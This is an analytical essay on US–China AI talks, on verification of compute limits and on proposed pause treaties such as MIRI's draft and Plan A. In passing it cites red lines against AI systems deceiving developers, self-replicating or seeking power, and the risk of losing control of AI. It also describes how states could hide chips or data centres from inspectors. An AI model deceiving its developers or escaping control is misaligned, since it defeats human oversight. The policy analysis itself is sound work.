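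Neither side has gained much from the other so far, so if the talks are a bargaining tactic, they have not yet worked. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, and China attended anyway. China has not publicly accepted American testing standards either. The talks could yield more in Miami, where the two sides will discuss trade and AI together. RSIS (2024), a school of international affairs in Singapore, argued after the Geneva talks that nobody can fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship. China's suspension of climate and drug talks in 2022 supports that view.

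The two countries' talks on AI are best seen as an undemanding test of whether they can do more. They could show progress without limiting any model, by agreeing on a definition of an incident, naming the officials who would answer a call, and sending a test message. If they cannot do this in a year of unusually good relations, a more ambitious agreement is unlikely.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments, partly because their agreements bind no one. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading Western and Chinese researchers to discuss extreme risks. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was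 that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others concerned systems deceiving their developers, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had quietly met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. People at such meetings can try out ideas that an official would first have to clear with several ministries.

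Unofficial talks have influenced governments before. From 1957, Soviet and Western scientists met at the Pugwash conferences. At first, most Soviet participants saw missile defences as harmless because they only protected people. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists helped to persuade the Soviet participants that such defences could speed up the arms race, and that the Soviet participants then took this argument to their leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, though Moscow had other reasons to sign it, including cost.

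AI scientists may have a harder task, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for competing companies that guard their methods. Chinese participants also have less freedom to disagree with their government in public, so outsiders can't always tell whether they are expressing their own views or official ones. Their ties to the government can be useful, though, since they mean that officials in Beijing are probably following the discussions.

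### Safety research that rivals can share

Sharing safety research with a rival can backfire because some of it also makes AI more capable. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as a safety technique, but it also turned them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines several kinds of safety research for four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in a shared tool.

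They concluded that verification research and shared protocols look like the most suitable areas. Verification is the means of checking that others are keeping an agreement. Both countries would need to trust the tools, and each would trust them more if its own engineers had helped design them. Shared protocols, such as procedures for testing a model or responding to an incident, can be useful without revealing anything about the models they apply to.

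Testing is harder to share, although Bessent emphasised it. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include questions about how to make one, and the results show which steps the model can already help with. A test of hacking ability may reveal flaws that the tester's own spies would like to use. The two governments could more safely compare how long they test a model before release, who conducts the tests and what result would stop a release. Each would then learn a good deal about how cautious the other is.

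American officials faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its bombs with coded locks, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not set one off. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt it. Soviet locks would help protect Americans from an unauthorised launch without helping the Soviet Union win a war. McNaughton could explain the principle without revealing how the American locks worked.

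Some AI safeguards will not divide so neatly into a principle and a secret. A method that reliably made a model obey its developers would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would also make the model more useful to an army. The United States might still want China to have it. If a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans as badly as one that obeyed, helping China control its AI would help protect Americans. American officials would see less reason to help if they thought a Chinese victory would be just as bad as a loss of control.

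The two countries share enough concerns to start talks on easier subjects. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy documents from governments and companies in both countries, in their original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how the systems reach decisions. This overlap gives officials problems to discuss that both sides already recognize, though it does not prove that the two governments would act on them together.

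## What would an agreement to limit AI need in order to hold?

Washington and Beijing would themselves have to enforce any agreement to limit AI. Each would need to expect to gain more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it. Each would also need to detect a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by the other, early enough to respond. In November 2026, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University built a model that shows how these requirements can conflict.

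### How much monitoring is enough?

In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause work on more capable AI while they continue safety research. Each can keep the pause or secretly break it. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

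| What a country does | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

Monitoring helps because a country that catches its rival cheating in time will restart its own programme, which is worth 1.0 to it, rather than wait and get 0.6. The rival is then in a race and 1.5 worse off than under the pause, whereas it would be only 0.7 better off if it were not caught in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent (0.7/2.2).

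The monitoring needed to deter a breakout depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to detect a rival's breakout and respond before the rival benefits from it. If inspectors would make an average of m findings a month against a cheating country, the chance that they make none in a window of w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be at most 1.5/2.2, so m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

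Governments will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, the number of findings a month. Moving from a race to a mutual pause raises a country's payoff by 1.5, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. This maximum equals the minimum needed to deter a breakout when the response window is 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than countries will accept.

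### Why the response window shrinks

Gan measures the window by how long the lagging country would need to reach the leader's level if that level stayed fixed. The lagging country advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. If learning closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and u is the initial ratio of progress from learning to progress from its own research, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months.

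Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research plus 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. It starts by gaining 16.7 points a month. At that pace, it would close the gap in six months, but it has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes 12. On these assumptions, which are close to Gan's, a six-month American lead would give Washington about a year to respond.

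A pause freezes the gap but not the supply of chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A country that breaks out two years into the pause has 16 times as much compute as at the start, so it does its own research four times as fast. The formula then gives a catch-up time of about five months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 5.7:

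| Months into the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response window (months) | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Findings a month needed to deter | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
| Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. By then, neither country has advanced, and the gap between them looks the same as on the first day.

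Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the window needed to about three and a half months and keeps the agreement going until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the window needed to 13.8 months, so the agreement cannot even begin. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after a warning, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. The two countries can make the pause safer and extend the agreement to month 25.5 if the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can check that it does.

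The window for responding to a breakout is shorter when countries are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original cost no agreement could begin. China has about a seventh of America's compute and would probably ask for a larger share of the world's chips in return for a pause. Each such concession would leave the United States less time to respond to a breakout.

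These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence for either. Racing also remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too, even after both have paid for monitoring. In the model, a country has lost its position once its rival passes the frozen level. Yet in the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first.

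A president may also find a 32 per cent chance of detection less reassuring than a theorist would. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

The agreement depends on the leader's threat to restart the race if its rival breaks out, and the danger of AI can make that threat less believable. Gan also ran the game with much higher risks, under which racing from the start has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Restarting is then so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival go ahead, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

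### What inspection gives away

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the harm it can do to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit the knowledge in a war. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off if they stopped.

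The trade-off is severe for AI. An inspector who knows where every data centre is, and how it gets its power and cooling, also has a list of targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. One who can see how a company trains its models may learn to copy them. American companies probably have more secrets to lose, while China, with less compute and a smaller nuclear arsenal, has more to fear from an attack.

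Suppose that, in Gan's example, inspection also reduces each country's security by 0.5. Only 1.0 of the gain is then left to offset the burden of monitoring, the window needed rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails within six months. A security loss of 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting.

According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would not have this reason for restraint.

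Domestic politics may also affect how much inspection rivals will accept. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The US–China record is mixed on this point, since new American presidents have both revived and ended climate cooperation.

### What inspectors can check

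Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and making sure that known chips do nothing forbidden. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close the technical methods are to working. He finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also assess methods that rely on people. The main options are these:

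| Method | Readiness | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Needs engineering | Where each new chip goes | Chips sold before it began |
| Visits to data centres | Ready | The chips at a known site | Hidden sites, and activity between visits |
| Power monitoring | Ready for large sites | A large, steady load | Whether the load comes from AI |
| Location checks on chips | Needs engineering | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing |
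| Recording network traffic | Needs research | Work that does not match what the owner declared | Undeclared sites |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research | How much computing a chip has done | Older chips, and tampering |
| Records of training runs | Needs research | Whether a developer trained a model as it says | Runs it never declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small projects with loyal staff |
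| Spying | Ready | Potentially any violation | Impossible to know in advance |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of plants could record each chip as it left and track it to a data centre. Tracking will become harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

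A chip could also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that more work to trace ownership would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

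Whether an inspector could find those chips depends on how many of them are in one place. Analysts count AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers that look odd beside a fairly small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of those below it. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^24 operations, the most that one proposed treaty would allow for training a model, if each chip ran at about 40 per cent of its top speed:

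| H100s at the site | Power (megawatts) | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Large cooling towers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10 months |

Satellites can therefore miss hidden sites that are well over a strict limit, and a government could disguise even larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the top of that range would need about 130 megawatts of power, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply it secretly.

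Splitting a large training run among many small sites is still difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. But the methods are improving quickly, so a treaty could not rely on this difficulty for long.

Inspectors at a declared data centre would need to know what the chips are doing. Software that examines power use and network activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator was not trying to disguise the work. A better check may be to record all data entering or leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that stores a time-stamped mathematical fingerprint of this traffic. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that its declared work produces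 the same traffic. The method does not require either side to trust the other's chips.

Inspectors could also check records of training runs. The developer would save copies of a model at intervals, along with a list of the data used in between. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether the results match the saved copies. Researchers have not yet shown that such a test is secure against a determined state.

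Meters inside the chips would give the most detailed information. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Each government would also have to trust meters in chips that the other country's companies designed.

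Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal what technical monitoring cannot, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple to set up. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for almost 18 years, even though the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Informants would probably reveal more to Beijing about American projects than to Washington about Chinese ones.

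No single detection method has to be very good if several work independently. Two independent methods that each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a breakout in time would together have a 36 per cent chance, which is more than Gan's example requires. But the methods may not be independent, because a government that can disguise a building can also choose staff who are unlikely to report what happens inside it.

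Some rules would be very hard to verify whatever the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. No army wants its rival to examine the software in its drones. The promise of human involvement in military decisions that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 would probably be hard to verify for the same reason.

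### The problem of better algorithms

Inspectors could count chips and still not know that someone had found a way to do more with them. Historically, better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years and 41 in five. Inspectors who could enforce a limit at first would eventually have to find machines that fit in an office.

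Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, a 2017 design built around attention, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A government that secretly made a similar discovery could break out of an agreement using chips that its rival had already counted and considered harmless.

The parties to an agreement therefore have to choose between restricting research, lowering the limits every year and accepting that the agreement will expire. The two most detailed plans for a US–China agreement differ on this choice.

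### A draft treaty and Plan A

Two research groups asked governments in 2026 to prepare for a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, had drafted a treaty the year before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its terms, and a version of the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. That month, six researchers at the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, which the project's *AI 2040* calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence but believe they can delay it until the world is ready.

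Both plans have the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint inspection, and then invite or press other countries to join. They differ in what happens next:

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stops | Before AI can automate AI research | About 2035, at the level of top human experts |
| How long | Until building superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades | About five years, or longer if necessary |
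| Limit on training | 10^24 operations | A ceiling that both countries raise together |
| New chips | Inspectors track them, and governments cap production | Inspectors track them, but compute keeps growing |
| Research on better methods | Forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed, but companies must publish it |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the cheat's data centres |

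The draft treaty's limits are strict. It would require developers to get approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and would ban larger ones. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so the rule leaves little room for cheating with small groups of chips.

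Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better methods would otherwise defeat any limit on computing. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Intelligence agencies would watch for forbidden work, and inspectors would interview researchers. The treaty would leave existing AI models in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

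The draft's weakness is that it requires so much of governments, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. The United States would give up its lead, both countries would forgo much of AI's economic value, and officials would gain powers over scientists that they could abuse. The counterargument is that superintelligence in the hands of a few executives or officials would threaten freedom far more. That is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but not for someone who doubts it is coming.

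A halt lasting decades would also have to survive many changes of government. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. Its examples are the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after less than three years, and the US–Russian limits on nuclear arms, which have now expired. Plan A therefore aims to finish in about ten years.

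In Plan A, the two governments make a deal in 2029. Companies keep developing AI in inspected data centres, under a limit that both countries raise at the same rate. When AI reaches the level of top human experts, the countries pause and use large numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The systems stay in closely guarded data centres in case they are untrustworthy.

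The plan assumes that the two governments would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using sales records and the power to compel companies to answer. If they did, a secret project would have only a small fraction of the world's compute and would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a project succeeding in its scenario below 10 per cent.

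That estimate depends heavily on how well the search for chips works. If it missed a million of today's 20 million chips, that would be 5 per cent of the stock, more than three times the 1.5 per cent that Plan A assumes. Even 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

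### What happens if Plan A breaks down?

Plan A would pause AI but not the construction of data centres, and Tom Davidson thinks this could make things much worse if the agreement broke down. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that kept to the agreement might therefore not learn of another country's breakout until it was over.

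Gan finds the same problem for a different reason, because growing compute also shortens the response window in his model. Plan A would slow that effect during the pause, when compute would double every one to three years rather than every six months. The greater difficulty is that the plan would make the two countries more alike. In its scenario, the United States begins with ten times as much compute as China and ends with less than twice as much, and both countries know the same methods. If the two are equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. In Gan's example, an agreement can begin only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to win.

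Plan A addresses this danger by letting each country destroy the other's data centres. The United States would build almost all of its new ones in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them coded permission. Each country would keep in storage roughly as much compute as it had before the deal, so a breakdown would return both to where they started.

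Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because if the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would also stop a country from punishing a cheat. By the late 2030s much of both economies would depend on the data centres, and a leader who hesitated for a few days might already have lost.

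Davidson suggests doing the opposite of Plan A, at least at first, by stopping production of AI chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Compute would then stop growing, so AI progress would be less explosive if the agreement broke down. But better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and it would make hidden chips more dangerous. Plan A favours hardware partly because it expects larger models that reason in readable text to be easier to supervise than smaller ones that do not. Davidson leans towards starting with software because the two countries could add chips later, whereas few governments would agree to destroy chips they already had.

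The choice depends on which danger a government could handle better. If inspectors could find nearly every chip, Davidson's version would be safer, because hidden projects would have little hardware to run stolen software on. If they could not, a freeze on chip production would let hidden projects keep their share of the world's compute while better methods made each chip more useful. The draft treaty tries to avoid both dangers by restricting chips and research together, but this would require the most intrusive controls.

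Critics also object that Plan A could shift the balance of power toward China. Davidson fears that China would be in a stronger position to win a race if the deal collapsed, although he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI taking control by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The deal would also slow China's main AI companies, so this argument is strongest if Beijing cares more about narrowing the American lead than about its own progress.

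Other critics reject the reason for a pause. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The argument for Plan A does not depend on that being inevitable, because even a modest chance of losing control of AI could justify a delay, especially since Plan A predicts that AI will bring extraordinary economic growth during the delay.

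According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments follow it. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### What governments could build before they agree

An agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and devices attached to existing data centres. Ansari's figures suggest that if work on secure meters inside chips began in 2027, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2035. Plan A estimates that simpler monitoring equipment would take one or two years, probably because it does not require replacing the chips.

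Trust in the equipment will be harder to obtain than the money to pay for it. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. To build trust, Baker and colleagues recommend trial programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices. The two governments could support both without accepting any limit on AI, and each would learn whether it could admit the other's inspectors without revealing too much.

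Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that he expects slowing the leader to slow the follower too. Gan's example partly supports him. In it, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, so the United States could pause alone for up to a year before China caught up. After that, it would need China's agreement.

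## What can other countries do while the two compete?

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need the United States and China, but other countries could do much of the preparation without them. In 2026 other governments supported a new scientific panel at the United Nations, joined a new organisation in Shanghai and signed declarations calling for independent tests of the most capable models. Many of them call themselves middle powers, meaning countries that can influence international rules but can't set them alone. In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos that such countries should act together because those left out of decisions are likely to be harmed by them.

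### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025, and neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting open to all 193 member states and to companies and researchers. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

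In its first findings, released in July, the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The US and Chinese governments might each believe independent experts even when they would not believe each other. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. The American vote suggests that the panel has too little legitimacy in Washington, which along with Beijing is where it matters most.

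On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested that countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

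A secretary-general can propose a framework but can't make governments adopt it. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China each have a veto. The timetable is also very short. Xinhua reports that the Dialogue next meets in May 2027. A year might be enough to agree on a list of tests, but probably not on a treaty, since WHO members took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement.

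### Shanghai and Chapel Hill

China says the United Nations should lead on AI, but it has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although the China Economic Review article describes WAICO as a way to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

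WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They don't include inspecting companies or limiting what those companies build. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. For a country with few engineers and no frontier developer, training is more useful today than a rule about superintelligence. China gains partners who may adopt its models and standards, in a forum without the United States.

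The United States has used the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2026, to argue against new institutions. It invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September and asked them not to create any body to govern AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to public safety. In their closing statement, the ministers warned against excessively strict rules for new technologies, the Thai news site RYT9 reports. China also signed the statement, according to *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), in the newsletter A Moveable Feed.

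The G20 can't force anyone to comply, but officials who oppose regulation at home can quote its statements. The United States offers its partners American technology and freedom from new rules, while China offers them training and membership of a new organisation. Neither offer requires the country making it to accept limits on its own models.

### Two declarations without the two powers

Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by the next day. The appeal lists Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among them. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of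 serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

That last idea would address a problem in the talks between Washington and Beijing, who have not agreed on when a new capability would oblige them to meet. But the signatories promised only to explore the idea. Several of them, including Canada and Germany, also belong to the G20, whose ministers had warned against strict regulation less than three weeks earlier. Diplomats can reconcile the two texts because neither defines what level of regulation would be too strict.

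The French president, Emmanuel Macron, organised the Paris Call of 9 November, which goes into more detail. Six governments signed at first. A day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed. The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and to be able to shut them down, including during training and internal use. The governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers.

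Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate". They also promise to follow standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those are presumably American authorities, and the US government is trying to avoid such standards.

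| Effort | Who takes part | United States | China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Voted against its members | Voted for them | Assess evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Opposes global governance of AI | Supports a UN role | Discuss |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Outside | Leads it | Train and cooperate |
| G20 | Large economies | Chairs it in 2026 | Member | Publish shared positions |
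| Finnish–Norwegian call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Ask companies and the UN to act |
| Paris Call | Nine governments, plus companies | Joined the talks, did not sign | Did not sign | Record voluntary promises |

### Southeast Asia and the map of AI research

CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are looking for AI partners in Southeast Asia. Indonesia and Laos helped found WAICO. In May 2026 China and ASEAN, the region's main association, gained a joint innovation centre for the AI industry, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Singapore joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in December 2025. The United States also decides which advanced chips the region can buy. Its licensing rule of November 2026 protects American technology, but it also encourages these countries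 to rely on American cloud companies by exempting American-owned buyers.

A country's research ties, like its diplomatic memberships, are a sign of where it stands between the United States and China. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited one another.

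Raw counts mostly show which countries publish a lot. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but the Tunisian papers were almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the Italian ones were about 5 per cent of Italy's. The researchers therefore compared the real network with random ones in which each country had, on average, the same number of partners and collaborations. They measured each tie as

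z = (observed papers − expected papers) / standard deviation,

and counted it as significant if z was above 2.

Suppose the random networks predict 100 joint papers between two countries, with a standard deviation of 10, and the real number is 125. Then z is 2.5. If years later the prediction is 300, with a standard deviation of 20, and the real number is 310, z is only 0.5. The two countries write more than twice as many papers together, but their collaboration is weaker by this measure. Roughly the same thing happened to the United States and China, whose joint work grew after 2000 but fell increasingly short of what their total output would predict.

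From 2017 to 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and old friends such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The trend favoured China. Among the 30 countries that publish most, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both. A larger group, including Brazil and Russia, moved only towards China, and India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved away from the United States at the same time. (Australia and Spain appear in the larger group, but another comparison in the same study has them moving towards both.)

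These research ties are a poor guide to political loyalty. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, and Singapore joined an American supply-chain group even though its research had shifted towards China. Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, worked more closely with American researchers over the period while exchanging more citations with China. The papers also only run to 2021, before the American chip controls. And a country can publish many papers without building a frontier model.

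Gallo and colleagues think countries tied to both powers could act as bridges and limit the split into incompatible standards. I find this plausible for shared testing methods, because scientists who already work together can agree on them fairly easily. It is less clear that joint research gives these countries' governments any power to make Washington or Beijing accept restrictions.

### What could other countries withhold?

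Chipmaking gives other countries their strongest leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory for AI chips. Japan supplies many of the other machines and materials needed to make chips. Together these countries could stop both American and Chinese compute from growing.

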